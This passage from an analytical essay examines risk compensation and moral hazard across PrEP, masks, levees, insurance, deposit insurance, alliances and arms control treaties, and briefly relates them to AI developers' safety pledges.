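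Critics reply that men on PrEP are tested more often, which turns up infections that would otherwise go unnoticed. aidsmap's *Meta-analysis finds high but variable STI rates in PrEP studies* describes an earlier analysis in which men on PrEP were 25 times more likely to get gonorrhoea than other gay men and 47 times more likely to get syphilis. That analysis came with a warning that PrEP studies had deliberately recruited men at high risk. These are good reasons to distrust the infection figures, but extra testing can't explain why men used condoms less. There is little evidence from other regions. *HIV Preventive Measures' Adoption Among Men Who Have Sex With Men* (2026), a review covering West and Central Africa, found one study across four countries that showed compensation and two others that suggested it.

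PrEP is still worthwhile even if men who take it use condoms less often. If a drug removes 99 per cent of the risk of HIV, exposure would have to rise a hundredfold to cancel the benefit. The drug does not protect against syphilis, though, so using condoms less often increases that risk. Many men presumably know this and accept it because antibiotics cure syphilis. If so, they are offsetting some of their protection without any false assurance.

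### The dispute over masks

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization warned that masks might create a false sense of security. *No evidence that mask-wearing in public places elicits risk compensation behavior* suggests that this concern may have delayed the use of masks. Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau argued in 2020 that the evidence did not support the warning and that the warning could hold back useful measures. But there was little evidence on Covid-19 itself. *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Millest, Saeed and colleagues, 2024) notes that a review at that stage had to draw on research into helmets, HPV vaccination and PrEP. The PrEP studies did not justify dismissing the idea of risk compensation altogether.

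*Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Yan, Bayham and colleagues, 2021) reported evidence of risk compensation. The study used smartphone location data to compare Americans' movements in the two weeks before and after a mask order. People spent 10 to 12 fewer minutes a day at home after orders covering public places, and 16 to 24 fewer after orders covering businesses. Visits to restaurants, where the risk of infection was high, also rose. The estimates accounted for the reopening of businesses and for people's growing weariness with staying in. However, comparisons between neighbouring states gave conflicting results, and Yan and colleagues could not tell whether infections rose or fell overall.

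These extra outings may be reasonable, because a mask order makes everyone else in the shop wear a mask too, so going out becomes safer. Yan and colleagues add that an order could help the economy recover if people had been overestimating the danger.

Millest and colleagues reviewed 47 papers and found no consistent evidence that masks make people more or less cautious. Of ten natural experiments on movement, five found that people went out more under mask rules, four found no change and one found that they went out less. People kept less physical distance when someone wore a mask in 10 of 13 laboratory experiments, but kept the same distance or more in five of six field experiments. The earlier finding that people stand closer when a mask is worn is therefore unusual for a field experiment. *Face masks increase compliance with physical distancing recommendations during the COVID-19 pandemic*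 (Seres, Balleyer and colleagues, 2021) found that people stood farther away when a mask was worn.

The field results deserve more weight on this point because people in a real queue could catch the disease, whereas many laboratory participants only moved a slider to show how close they would stand to a figure on a screen. In public, people who see a mask may also think that its wearer is ill or would like more space.

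### The levee effect

A levee is an embankment designed to hold back river floods up to a certain height, so it stops small, frequent floods but not the largest. The land behind it stays dry for years, and people build there. When a flood finally tops or breaks the levee, there is much more to destroy. The American geographer Gilbert White warned in the 1940s that flood works could encourage building in dangerous places, and researchers now call this the levee effect.

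Suppose a town has $100 million of buildings on a floodplain. A small flood comes every ten years on average and destroys a tenth of their value, and a large one comes every hundred years and destroys half. A levee then stops all the small floods but none of the large ones.

| | Average loss per year | Loss in a large flood |
|---|---|---|
| No levee, $100 million of buildings | $1.5 million | $50 million |
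| Levee, same buildings | $0.5 million | $50 million |
| Levee, $150 million of buildings | $0.75 million | $75 million |
| Levee, $300 million of buildings | $1.5 million | $150 million |

The levee removes two-thirds of the average loss, so the value of the buildings would have to triple before the average loss returned to its earlier level. But every new house adds to the loss in a large flood, so a town can lose less on average than it did before the levee and still face a larger disaster.

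National loss figures are weak evidence of offsetting behaviour. Knox (2022) notes that American flood losses in the second half of the twentieth century were 2.5 times as high as before, at $3 billion a year, even though the country had spent billions on flood protection. But the economy also grew several times over, so there would have been more property to flood in any case.

In *A Flood of Construction*, Georgic and Klaiber (2022) compared areas that gained a levee with areas that had none, and found that a new levee raised the rate of housebuilding by more than 50 per cent. The effect weakened over time but lasted for decades. They concluded that the extra building may partly offset the benefit of further levees.

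Meng Ding, Peirong Lin and colleagues combined records of thousands of American levee systems with about 70 years of land-use data. In *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, on Springer Nature Communities, they report that after a levee was built, urban growth on the protected floodplain accelerated more than growth in the surrounding county. Results varied widely between counties, and in some, growth slowed. The effect was stronger in the central and western United States, and it seems to have reversed over time, which the researchers attribute to tighter floodplain regulation.

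UC Davis' *Behind the Levee* reports that levees in one district on the Mississippi system prevented $51 million of flood damage a year but increased the risk of damage for a third of the homes. That increase could occur without any change in behaviour, because water that gets over a levee can do far more lasting damage than an ordinary flood. If people put up some of the buildings there because of the levees, the $51 million overstates the savings, since those buildings would otherwise have stood elsewhere.

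It is harder to show that people build behind levees because they misjudge the risk. Lin, McDermott and Michaels studied housing along the American Atlantic and Gulf coasts. In 1990, housing there still reflected a long history of avoiding low ground, but over the next twenty years net construction was about as high in places prone to flooding and sea-level rise as in safer ones. Within densely built areas, it was higher in the places at risk. They doubt that ignorance or moral hazard alone can explain this, and think people accept the risk to live near a city.

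### Why levees differ from helmets

Building houses behind a levee is harder to undo than cycling too confidently, because houses stand for decades. Once a neighbourhood exists, its residents have good reason to ask for a higher levee. In *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments*, Ouazad and Kahn (2025) calculate that governments that can't commit to a long-term plan tend to build too much flood protection and maintain larger systems.

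A developer who builds behind a levee may also have sold the property by the time the flood comes. In CapRadio's *Scientists say levees can increase flood risk and long term damage* (2016), Nicholas Pinter of UC Davis criticises the levees around Natomas, a district of Sacramento, arguing that developers take the profits while residents and taxpayers carry the long-term risk. He does not object to levees around an existing city centre. A cyclist who rides too fast mostly injures himself, whereas a developer can know exactly how weak a levee is and build anyway, because others bear the losses.

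On a dry day, residents can't tell by looking at a levee whether it will hold in a large flood. Official maps can add to the confusion. Vinnakota (2023) explains that when the American government accredits a levee, it redraws the flood insurance zones behind it and changes the rules on who must buy cover. Homeowners could easily take this to mean that the danger has gone. The levee also stops the small floods from which they might have learned that the danger remains.

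### When protection leads to more risk

Whether a protection backfires seems to depend more on whether fear of that particular harm was holding people back than on how hard it is to tell if the protection works. Many gay men used condoms largely because of HIV, people stayed at home in 2020 largely because of Covid-19, and builders had long avoided low ground because it flooded. When something seemed to deal with the danger, at least some of them relaxed. In contrast, few teenagers put off sex for fear of cervical cancer, and there is little sign that HPV vaccination changes what girls do, even though they can't tell whether the vaccine has worked. Cyclists also have plenty of reasons to ride carefully besides the risk of a head injury. This pattern fits Hedlund's condition that people need a motive to change their behaviour, but a handful of cases compared after the fact can't prove it.

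As with Schneier's burglar alarms, how long people trust a protection too much depends on how soon they see it fail. A man on PrEP is tested regularly, but a family behind a levee may wait fifty years for a flood that tops it, and by then a suburb may have been built around them.

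## Moral hazard in insurance, banking and alliances

The developer behind the levee shows a kind of carelessness that economists have studied most closely in insurance and banking, where they can usually see who pays for what. Political scientists later borrowed the theory to explain why some governments and rebels risk war.

### Hidden action

*The RAND Health Insurance Experiment, Three Decades Later* (Aron-Dine, Einav and Finkelstein, 2013) traces the modern academic use of "moral hazard" to Kenneth Arrow, who wrote in 1963 that "medical insurance increases the demand for medical care". *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) gives a more general account, in which the problem may arise when people share a risk and one of them can privately change the odds. If an insurer could observe everything its customers did, it could write a contract that penalised the careless ones. It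 usually can't, so it has to cover careful and careless people on the same terms.

In the basic model, an actor takes more care as long as the extra care costs less than the loss it saves him. If someone else covers a share *k* of the loss, the same care saves him only (1 − *k*) times as much, so he stops sooner.

Suppose a precaution costs 6 and cuts the chance of losing 100 from 20 per cent to 10 per cent. It saves an uninsured owner 10 on average, so he pays for it. If an insurer covers half the loss, the precaution saves him only 5, and he stops taking it. Any cover above 40 per cent would have the same effect.

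The owner still bears the cost. Once the insurer learns that its customers are careless, it has to charge 10 for half cover instead of 5. He then pays 10 in premiums and loses another 10 on average, or 20 in all. Without insurance he would have paid 6 for the precaution and lost 10 on average, or 16 in all. He may still prefer the policy, because it spares him a sudden loss of 100. But Mark Pauly pointed out in a 1968 reply to Arrow, reprinted in *The economics of moral hazard* (2010), that people who use medical care as if it were free may not want insurance at the premium their behaviour makes necessary. They would all gain if everyone held back, but one customer's restraint barely changes the premium.

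Insurers respond by leaving part of the loss with the customer. Arnott and Stiglitz (1989) point out that complete cover removes any incentive to avoid the accident, so competitive markets typically offer incomplete cover. Holmstrom showed that the best accident policy includes a deductible, an initial part of the loss that the customer pays. He also showed that any additional information about the customer's conduct, however imperfect, can make both sides better off. This supports including some inspection in an agreement even when full verification is impossible.

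These remedies reduce the problem but don't remove it. In one of Holmstrom's examples, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine runs before it breaks down. The owner can't see the effort, so he pays more the longer the machine runs. Even under the best contract of this kind, the repairman makes half the effort he would if the owner could watch him, and the machine runs half as long on average.

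### The RAND experiment

Econlib's account of Amy Finkelstein's work describes two ways health insurance could change people's behavior. People who know they are insured might smoke more or exercise less, which economists call ex ante moral hazard. They might also use more treatment because they don't pay the full price, which economists call ex post moral hazard. Only the first resembles the worry about weak agreements, because it makes the harm itself more likely.

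The best evidence on both comes from an experiment that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran in the 1970s and early 1980s. RAND randomly assigned families at six sites to insurance plans. Some got free care, and others paid 25, 50 or 95 per cent of their bills up to an annual limit. *The Health Insurance Experiment* (Brook, Keeler and colleagues, 2006) reports that people who paid 95 per cent spent about 30 per cent less than people with free care, and people who paid 25 per cent spent 20 per cent less. Most of the saving came from people not going to the doctor in the first place. Those who had to pay cut back on effective treatment about as much as on treatment that rarely works.

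The exact size of the effect is in some doubt. Aron-Dine and colleagues warn that people who expected to be ill may have been keener to take part if RAND offered them a generous plan, which could bias the comparison. They also object to later writers condensing the results into one number, an elasticity of −0.2, which means that a 10 per cent rise in price reduces spending by about 2 per cent. The plans had annual limits, so a family did not face a single price all year.

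RAND found no sign of ex ante moral hazard, though. People who had to pay more of their own bills did not take better care of themselves, and rates of smoking and obesity did not change. This fits Adolph's point about the broken neck, since insured customers who get lung cancer still suffer the disease. But the experiment was a rather weak test. Every plan capped a family's yearly payments at $1,000 or less, so nobody faced the full cost of a serious illness, and three to five years is a short time to change such habits.

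### Deposit insurance

Bank losses are purely financial, so someone else can bear them in full. Deposit insurance promises savers their money back if their bank fails. It can prevent panics in which savers all withdraw at once and bring down a sound bank, but it also removes savers' reason to care what the bank does with their money. The bank's owners can then make riskier loans, keep the profit if the loans are repaid and leave much of the loss to the insurer if they aren't.

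Eight American states passed deposit insurance laws between 1907 and 1917, long before the federal government did. Only state-chartered banks could join, so insured and uninsured banks operated in the same towns. In *Stealing Deposits*, Calomiris and Jaremski (2016) compared the insured banks with national banks in the same states and with both kinds of bank in neighbouring states. They estimate that insurance raised an insured bank's deposits by about 31 per cent and its loans by about 25 per cent. It also reduced cash as a share of the bank's assets by 3.5 percentage points, and capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses first, by 2.6 points.

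Nebraska and South Dakota passed deposit insurance laws in 1909, but these took effect only after further legislation, in 1911 and 1916 respectively. Deposits in their state banks jumped only once the insurance was working, which makes it less likely that some other local change caused the increase.

Savers also stopped paying attention to how safe their banks were. Before insurance, they moved money away from banks that had lent out a large share of their assets or had foreclosed on a lot of property, and towards banks with more capital. Calomiris and Jaremski found that these factors had almost no effect on where people put their money when banks were insured. The change was greatest during the First World War, when crop prices almost doubled and banks lent heavily to farmers.

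The insurance was much weaker than savers believed. Member banks paid into each scheme's fund, which could demand only a limited amount from them in an emergency and had no state guarantee. The fund might cover a few isolated bank failures, but not the losses from a collapse in farm prices across the region. When prices fell in the early 1920s, the schemes failed one after another, and in every state except Texas some depositors lost money.

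State deposit insurance is perhaps the clearest case of false assurance in any field with good data. Savers trusted the schemes too much, and both savers and bankers changed their behavior. It is less certain that the schemes left people worse off overall. Wheelock and Wilson found that insured banks in Kansas failed far more often than uninsured ones, and Hooks and Robinson found a higher failure rate among insured banks in Texas. But Chung and Richardson found no connection between deposit insurance and bank suspensions. Aldunate, who compared three pairs of states, found that insured banks attracted more deposits but did not take more risk. Calomiris and Jaremski reply that Aldunate used too few states and only one year on either side of each law.

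Calomiris and Jaremski call their evidence that insurance increased risk conclusive, which seems too strong. Their bank-level results come from only three state schemes, and most of the effect appeared in counties where crops were booming. Before the war, insured banks reduced their cash by only 0.4 percentage points of assets, although they cut their capital almost as much as they did over the whole period. Insurance may have done more to let bankers take risks they already wanted to take than to encourage new ones.

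Most international comparisons have found that deposit insurance makes banks riskier. Demirguc-Kunt and Detragiache (2000), in *Does Deposit Insurance Increase Banking System Stability?*, studied 61 countries from 1980 to 1997 and found that deposit insurance tended to make banking systems less stable, particularly where institutions were weak and the cover was extensive. The World Bank's *Deposit Insurance and the Global Financial Crisis* describes a later study of 4,109 banks in 96 countries, in which generous insurance was associated with more risk from 2004 to 2006 and less risk during the crisis of 2007 to 2009. The overall effect was harmful even though half the years studied were crisis years, which are normally much rarer than calm ones. Good supervision reduced the harm in calm years and increased the benefit in the crisis.

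A country might adopt deposit insurance because its banks are already in trouble. Calomiris and Chen (2018), in *The Spread of Deposit Insurance and the Global Rise in Bank Asset*, found that governments were more likely to introduce or expand it during recessions and after banking crises. To separate the effect of insurance from these conditions, they looked at changes they could attribute to international influences, such as International Monetary Fund endorsements and European Union requirements. More generous insurance still led to more lending, a larger share of mortgages and more frequent and severe crises. The method assumes that these influences did not make banks riskier in some other way, which is debatable, since joining the European Union affects a country's banks in many ways. The results held when they allowed for capital flows and financial liberalisation.

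### Defence promises

A defence treaty resembles an insurance policy because one government promises to bear part of the losses if another is attacked. The protected government may then provoke its neighbours or refuse compromises it would otherwise have accepted.

On the whole, the historical record doesn't show that defence pacts make states more likely to start disputes. In a 2003 study of disputes between states from 1816 to 1944, the political scientist Brett Ashley Leeds found that states were less likely to start a dispute with a country that had defence promises from others, and more likely to start one when their own allies had promised to join an attack or stay neutral. Jesse Johnson and Leeds later extended the period to 2001 and found that states in defence pacts were no more likely than others to start disputes. Some of this could be a selection effect, because governments probably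 avoid making promises to reckless neighbours, just as insurers turn away high-risk customers.

Brett Benson argues in a 2012 book on alliances that governments understand moral hazard and design their treaties to limit it. They can promise help only if the ally did not start the fight, or leave the ally unsure whether help will come. Germany's 1879 treaty with Austria-Hungary, for example, required full military support only against a Russian attack. In July 1914 the German government went well beyond this and assured Austria-Hungary of its support for action against Serbia, and Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia later that month. When the United States signed a defence treaty with Taiwan in 1954, it also obtained a written understanding that Taiwan's government would use force only by joint agreement, except in an emergency requiring self-defence.

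Conditions in an alliance have the same weakness as an insurer's small print. The protector has to find out who started the fight, which is Holmstrom's problem of hidden action, and must be willing to stand aside if the ally did. That may be hard once the ally is losing. Bank regulators face a similar temptation to rescue. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the American authorities protected even the deposits above the legal insurance limit. Anginer and Demirguc-Kunt (2024) note in *Deposit Insurance and Market Discipline* that the failure revived the debate about insurance and risk-taking. Still, governments seem to stay out of their allies' conflicts fairly often. Michael Beckley searched the American record from 1948 to 2010 for cases in which allies had dragged the United States into a conflict, and found only five plausible ones.

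In a 2014 model, Benson, Adam Meirowitz and Kristopher Ramsay showed that moral hazard can even be the purpose of an alliance. Suppose a strong state is thinking of making demands on a weaker one. On its own, the weaker state would give in because it would lose too much in a war. With an ally to bear some of the losses, it would rather fight. If the strong state expects this willingness to fight, it may be deterred from making the demands, and no war takes place.

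This argument holds only if the enemy also believes the promise. A vague promise might encourage the ally without deterring the enemy. In April 2008 NATO declared that Georgia would one day become a member, but gave no date and did not guarantee its defence. That August, Georgian forces shelled the breakaway city of Tskhinvali, and Russia invaded. An inquiry for the European Union later concluded that the shelling had started the open war, though it also blamed Russia for years of provocation. It isn't clear that the NATO declaration influenced Georgia's decision, and American officials say they had warned its president not to use force.

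### Humanitarian intervention

Alan Kuperman made a more troubling version of the argument in a 2008 article on the Balkans. He noted that governments often commit mass killings in retaliation for a rebellion. If groups expect outsiders to rescue the victims, rebellion becomes less risky and more likely to succeed, so more groups attempt it. But help usually comes too late to save many of the civilians. Kuperman compared the expectation of rescue to an imperfect insurance policy and concluded that it causes some massacres.

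Kuperman's evidence came largely from the rebels' own statements. He argued that Bosnia's Muslim leaders pressed ahead with independence in 1992, although the Serb forces were far better armed, because they expected international help. In Kosovo, ethnic Albanians had resisted Serbian rule peacefully for years before the Kosovo Liberation Army began attacking the police. One of its leaders, Hashim Thaçi, later acknowledged that the group had known its attacks would bring reprisals against civilians. The rebels' gamble succeeded when NATO bombed Serbia in 1999 and Serbian forces withdrew.

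These two cases show that hope of rescue can influence a decision to rebel, but not how often it does. Kuperman chose places where rebels fought and outsiders eventually intervened, and a fair test would also include groups with similar hopes that stayed peaceful. Other events also encouraged the rebellion in Kosovo. The 1995 peace agreement for Bosnia did nothing for Kosovo, which discredited the peaceful movement there, and when order broke down in Albania in 1997, the rebels could easily get weapons. Alex Bellamy and Paul Williams argued in a 2012 reply to Kuperman that interventions are too rare for rebels to count on, and that local conditions explain most rebellions better.

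Andrew Kydd and Scott Straus's 2013 model includes the government's choices as well as the rebels'. The prospect of intervention may embolden rebels, but it also gives the government a reason not to commit massacres. Atrocities can therefore fall even if wars become more common. The emboldening effect is smaller when the outsider wants only to stop the killing and doesn't favour the rebels' political demands. As a remedy, Kuperman proposes that outsiders refuse to help rebels unless the government's retaliation is grossly disproportionate, and that they put more effort into supporting peaceful movements.

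The analogy between insurance and military intervention is somewhat loose. An insurer restores what a customer has lost, while an air campaign helps rebels win something they never had. In Kosovo, the commanders made the decisions but villagers suffered most of the reprisals, so the commanders had reason to discount the villagers' deaths whether or not they expected NATO to intervene.

### What a weak agreement insures

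Most weak agreements pay nobody's losses, so they can create moral hazard only on a broad definition. Arnott and Stiglitz use one in *Moral Hazard and Optimal Commodity Taxation*, where they apply the term to any insurance that changes the odds of an accident, "be it explicit or implicit". An agreement can provide implicit insurance if its members expect help in a crisis, as Georgia perhaps did. Even a crisis hotline could have a little of this effect if leaders relied on it to get them out of confrontations. Similarly, a company that followed the same code as its competitors can share the blame with them if something goes wrong. It may also be able to reduce the damages it has to pay by showing a court the code as proof that it took reasonable care.

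An actor responds to the cover he expects, whether or not it exists. If the owner in the earlier example wrongly believes that someone will pay half his loss, he still drops the precaution. He then bears the whole average loss of 20 himself instead of paying 16. A hollow promise of help can create both moral hazard and false assurance, as the American deposit schemes did.

Economists call a loss that falls on outsiders an externality. For example, a factory that pollutes a river takes too little care because people downstream bear the damage. Unlike moral hazard, this problem exists before anyone signs an agreement. The table compares the two for a company that could again spend 6 to cut the chance of a loss of 100 by ten percentage points.

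| Situation | Loss the company bears | What the precaution saves it | Does it take the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders bear 30, no agreement | 70 | 7 | Yes |
| Outsiders bear 30, agreement reduces its liability by 20 | 50 | 5 | No |
| Outsiders bear 60, no agreement | 40 | 4 | No |
| Outsiders bear 60, agreement changes nobody's share | 40 | 4 | No |

Only the second row shows an agreement causing moral hazard, by shifting part of the loss away from the company. In the last two rows, the company is careless with or without the agreement. AI developers whose accidents would mostly hurt other people are in that position before they make any pledge. To show that a pledge created moral hazard, a critic would have to show that it reduced the share of the loss developers expected to bear.

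## Whether arms control lulls governments and publics

Critics of arms control treaties worry that a government will sign, relax and stop watching, a simpler concern than moral hazard. People have complained of this lulling effect since at least the naval treaties of the 1920s. But an agreement can also have a stimulating effect, prompting more arms spending or monitoring, often because generals and legislators want something in return for their support.

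### When watching pays

Suppose a government can spend *c* to monitor a rival and so avert a loss *L* if the rival is cheating. If the government puts the chance of cheating at *p*, monitoring saves it *pL* on average, so monitoring is worth its cost only when *p* is greater than *c*/*L*. With a cost of 1 and a loss of 20, the threshold is 5 per cent.

Then the two governments sign a treaty, and the first government's estimate of the chance of cheating drops from 10 per cent to 3. It stops monitoring. If the chance really has fallen to 3 per cent, this is sensible, because the government saves 1 and accepts an average loss of 0.6. If the chance is still 10 per cent, the average loss is 2, and the government should have kept monitoring. It stops in both cases because it acts on its estimate. The rival may also notice that monitoring has stopped and cheat more.

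Treaty inspections may make monitoring cheaper, which lowers the threshold of suspicion at which it is worthwhile. If a government gives up some of its own defences, cheating would hurt it more, which also lowers the threshold. But some cheating is very hard to find, and if monitoring catches only a share *q* of it, the threshold rises to *c*/(*qL*).

| Situation | *c* | *L* | *q* | Threshold | Does monitoring pay if *p* is 3%? |
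|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 1 | 20 | 100% | 5% | No |
| Inspections make monitoring cheaper | 0.4 | 20 | 100% | 2% | Yes |
| Cheating would do more damage | 1 | 50 | 100% | 2% | Yes |
| Monitoring catches one cheat in five | 1 | 20 | 20% | 25% | No |

In the last row, even a government that put the chance of cheating at 20 per cent would not monitor, with or without a treaty.

### Budgets, voters and awkward facts

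Vigilance can also fall even if no expert changes their estimate of the danger. Voters may lose interest after seeing a treaty signed on television, and legislators may then cut the defence budget. Officials who find a violation may prefer not to talk about it.

Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, emphasises this last possibility. She argues that elected leaders become invested in existing agreements as soon as they take office, since no government wants to tell voters that they are less safe than before. In her account, governments therefore play down violations, and people who object get a reputation as alarmists. Dodge wrote the study for the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank that has long criticised arms control, as titles such as Trachtenberg's *Overselling and Underperforming* (2021) and the institute's *Challenging the Arms Control Mythology* (2026)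 suggest.

Christopher Ford, the former American official who gave the Hudson Institute lecture on the traps of arms control, argues that governments find it easier to ignore cheating than to admit it, because admitting it may force them to choose between leaving the treaty, building more weapons and going to war. He adds that verification has to detect cheating early enough for a government to respond and avoid defeat.

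The evidence that arms control lulls governments and publics is mixed. American officials suspected by 2011 that Russia had tested a cruise missile prohibited by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, but the government did not publicly accuse Russia until 2014. However, a president who dislikes a treaty has as much reason to find violations as one who negotiated it has to overlook them. The Reagan administration alleged seven Soviet violations of various agreements in 1984, thirteen in 1985 and eighteen in 1986, according to American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament*. A 1988 study led by Gloria Duffy judged all but one of the allegations inaccurate, ambiguous or no longer relevant.

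### The Lynn-Jones study

The best-known study of the question is Sean Lynn-Jones's chapter on the lulling and stimulating effects of arms control, in *Superpower Arms Control* (1987), edited by Carnesale and Haass. The book compared what people had predicted about US-Soviet agreements with what happened afterwards. One test was whether the United States spent less on defence after signing, and a reviewer in Foreign Affairs summarised the answer as "quite the contrary".

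The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned the volume, but that is a weak reason to discount it, because the agency's director at the time, Kenneth Adelman, had little enthusiasm for arms control. A stronger objection is that spending is a crude measure of vigilance. A government can buy more submarines and still give less attention to the particular danger a treaty covers.

Other historians and analysts describe the same pattern. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, finds that American leaders combined arms control with arsenal improvements that reassured allies and domestic critics. Bunn (1990) defends negotiated agreements in *Arms Control's Enduring Worth* but concedes that talks often serve to justify new weapons as bargaining chips. The Arms Control Association's *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization* casts more doubt on a strong link between weapons spending and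 successful agreements, although it mainly disputes the idea that spending produces agreements.

Much of the stimulating effect comes from the American constitution, which requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. A minority of sceptics can therefore demand new weapons or better monitoring in exchange for their votes. They have no such leverage over a pledge that needs nobody's consent. Lulling may therefore be more likely under weaker and less formal agreements than the American treaty record suggests.

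### The 1963 test ban

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, were uneasy about it, and the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library and Museum's *John F. Kennedy Library releases 1963 Presidential Recording on Nuclear Test Ban* (2007) describes a White House recording about their opposition. They eventually supported the treaty but set out their concerns in a statement of 12 August, which the Office of the Historian's *August 1963* lists among the official documents. Their most serious concern was that euphoria in the West would gradually reduce its vigilance and its willingness to pay for defence.

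They asked for four safeguards:

- a vigorous programme of underground tests
- well-funded weapons laboratories that could keep their scientists
- readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere quickly
- better means of detecting other countries' tests

Papers Past's *Senate Begins Debate* reported that President Kennedy agreed on 9 September to reassure Congress that the treaty would not halt American atomic development. In a letter to the Senate's two party leaders the next day, Kennedy (1963) said he wanted to dispel any fears on the subject and committed his administration to the safeguards. The Senate approved the treaty two weeks later by 80 votes to 19.

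The government largely kept its word. The United States averaged more than forty tests a year for the rest of the 1960s. Gerber (2023), in *Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty*, notes that underground testing increased after the treaty, and the National Security Archive concludes that the treaty helped the superpowers develop weapons because it made underground tests routine. A week after the treaty took effect, the United States launched its first pair of Vela satellites, built to detect nuclear explosions in space. Defence spending fell by about 8 per cent in the 1965 fiscal year, before the Vietnam War drove it up, but the big missile purchases of the early 1960s were already ending.

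From late 1958 to September 1961, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union refrained from nuclear testing under an earlier, weaker agreement. It rested on little more than declarations of intent, with no treaty, inspections or penalties. A speaker in the 1963 Senate debate, preserved in the CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, argued that American weapons laboratories had stayed highly efficient during this moratorium and had even hired staff. He pointed out that the United States resumed underground tests only two weeks after the Soviet Union began testing again.

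The Americans, however, took almost eight months to resume tests in the atmosphere. Kennedy told the public in March 1962 that a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never take place. This was a modest form of lulling, and it did not require anyone to trust the Soviet Union. The Chiefs' demand for readiness to test in the atmosphere was a response to that experience. So the informal moratorium seems to have reduced preparedness somewhat, while the formal treaty, with its safeguards, mostly increased it.

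The administration could accept some risk of cheating partly because it thought cheating would gain the Soviet Union little. Kennedy told the Senate that tests by both sides since 1959 had not substantially altered the strategic balance. In terms of the formula, he believed that *L* was small. The Chiefs were less sure, and the safeguards accommodated both views.

### SALT I

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced two agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each superpower to two missile-defence sites, and an interim agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. American defence spending fell in the years that followed, which at first looks like evidence of lulling. The table shows federal spending on national defence, with the last column adjusted for consumer prices.

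| Fiscal year | Billions of dollars | Billions of 1972 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 81.9 | 98 |
| 1972 | 79.2 | 79 |
| 1976 | 89.6 | 66 |
| 1980 | 134.0 | 68 |

US defense spending fell by about 20 per cent in real terms in the four years before SALT I and by about 17 per cent in the four years after it. The fall began long before the signing, largely because the United States was withdrawing from Vietnam. Time's *The Detente Dilemma*, an insider's account of the Nixon administration, reverses the lulling argument by describing budget cuts as a cause of support for SALT rather than a result of it. In this account, Congress was already cutting the budget, and the Pentagon, which had been wary of SALT, came to support it as a way to stop the Soviet Union from pulling ahead.

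The public does not seem to have relaxed for long either. In 1969, about half of Americans told Gallup that the country spent too much on defence. That share fell to 36 per cent in early 1976 and 14 per cent in early 1980, whereas it should have risen after 1972 if SALT had persuaded people that the danger was over. Soviet behaviour and the end of the Vietnam War probably explain most of the fall, so the polls can't rule out a small lulling effect.

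The Pentagon sought new weapons almost immediately after SALT I. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, told Congress that he could support the agreements only if it also funded the Trident submarine, the B-1 bomber and other programmes. He also asked for money to develop a long-range cruise missile for submarines, which the interim agreement did not cover. President Carter later cancelled the B-1, but Trident and the cruise missile went ahead. The Joint Chiefs also insisted on strong intelligence, modernisation and research, much as they had in 1963.

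The agreement also left both sides free to put several warheads on each missile. Wolfsthal (2020), who defends negotiated limits in *Why Arms Control?*, calls this omission one of the most glaring lapses in the history of arms control. Ford argues that the limit on launchers helped push the superpowers towards such missiles, which reduced stability because one incoming warhead could destroy several in their silo. But the United States had begun to deploy them in 1970, two years before it signed SALT I, so the agreement cannot have started the trend.

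Dodge draws a different lesson from these years, noting that the Soviet Union greatly increased the number and lethality of its warheads after 1972, although many Americans had expected restraint on missile defence to make such a buildup unnecessary. This is a fair criticism of the forecast, but much weaker evidence that the treaty lulled Washington, which was adding warheads too. Dodge also says the ABM Treaty prohibited missile-defence research, but it restricted development, testing and deployment, not research. The United States did close its only missile-defence site in the mid-1970s. Wolfsthal attributes this to immature technology and thinks the treaty probably saved the country billions of dollars.

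Several historians now doubt that American leaders ever saw SALT mainly as a way to reduce tensions. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) describes recent scholarship arguing that Washington used the talks far more competitively than the usual account allows. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and military advantage at once in the ABM Treaty. A government that negotiates for advantage has hardly been lulled, though it may still misjudge its rival.

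### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention is the case most favourable to the lulling argument. It opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons but provides for no inspections. A government that suspects another of violating it can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

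The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. In 1973 and 1974 it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes and factories that developed anthrax, plague and other diseases as weapons. By some estimates, the whole Soviet programme employed about 60,000 people at its height. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* says Russia "did not comply fully" with the convention, which understates the violation.

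Western governments had some suspicion that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention. In September 1975, six months after the convention took effect, the Boston Globe reported that American intelligence suspected germ-weapons work at several Soviet sites. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States asked for an explanation in 1980, and in 1984 the Reagan administration formally accused the Soviet Union of breaking the convention. But Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin acknowledged the violation in 1992.

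This history casts some doubt on the 1988 study that dismissed nearly all of Reagan's allegations. The one it upheld was presumably that the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk broke the ABM Treaty. The Soviet Union later admitted the violation and dismantled the radar. If so, the study wrongly dismissed the most serious charge, the one about germ weapons. Without inspections, a careful outsider had little chance of telling a sound accusation from a bad one.

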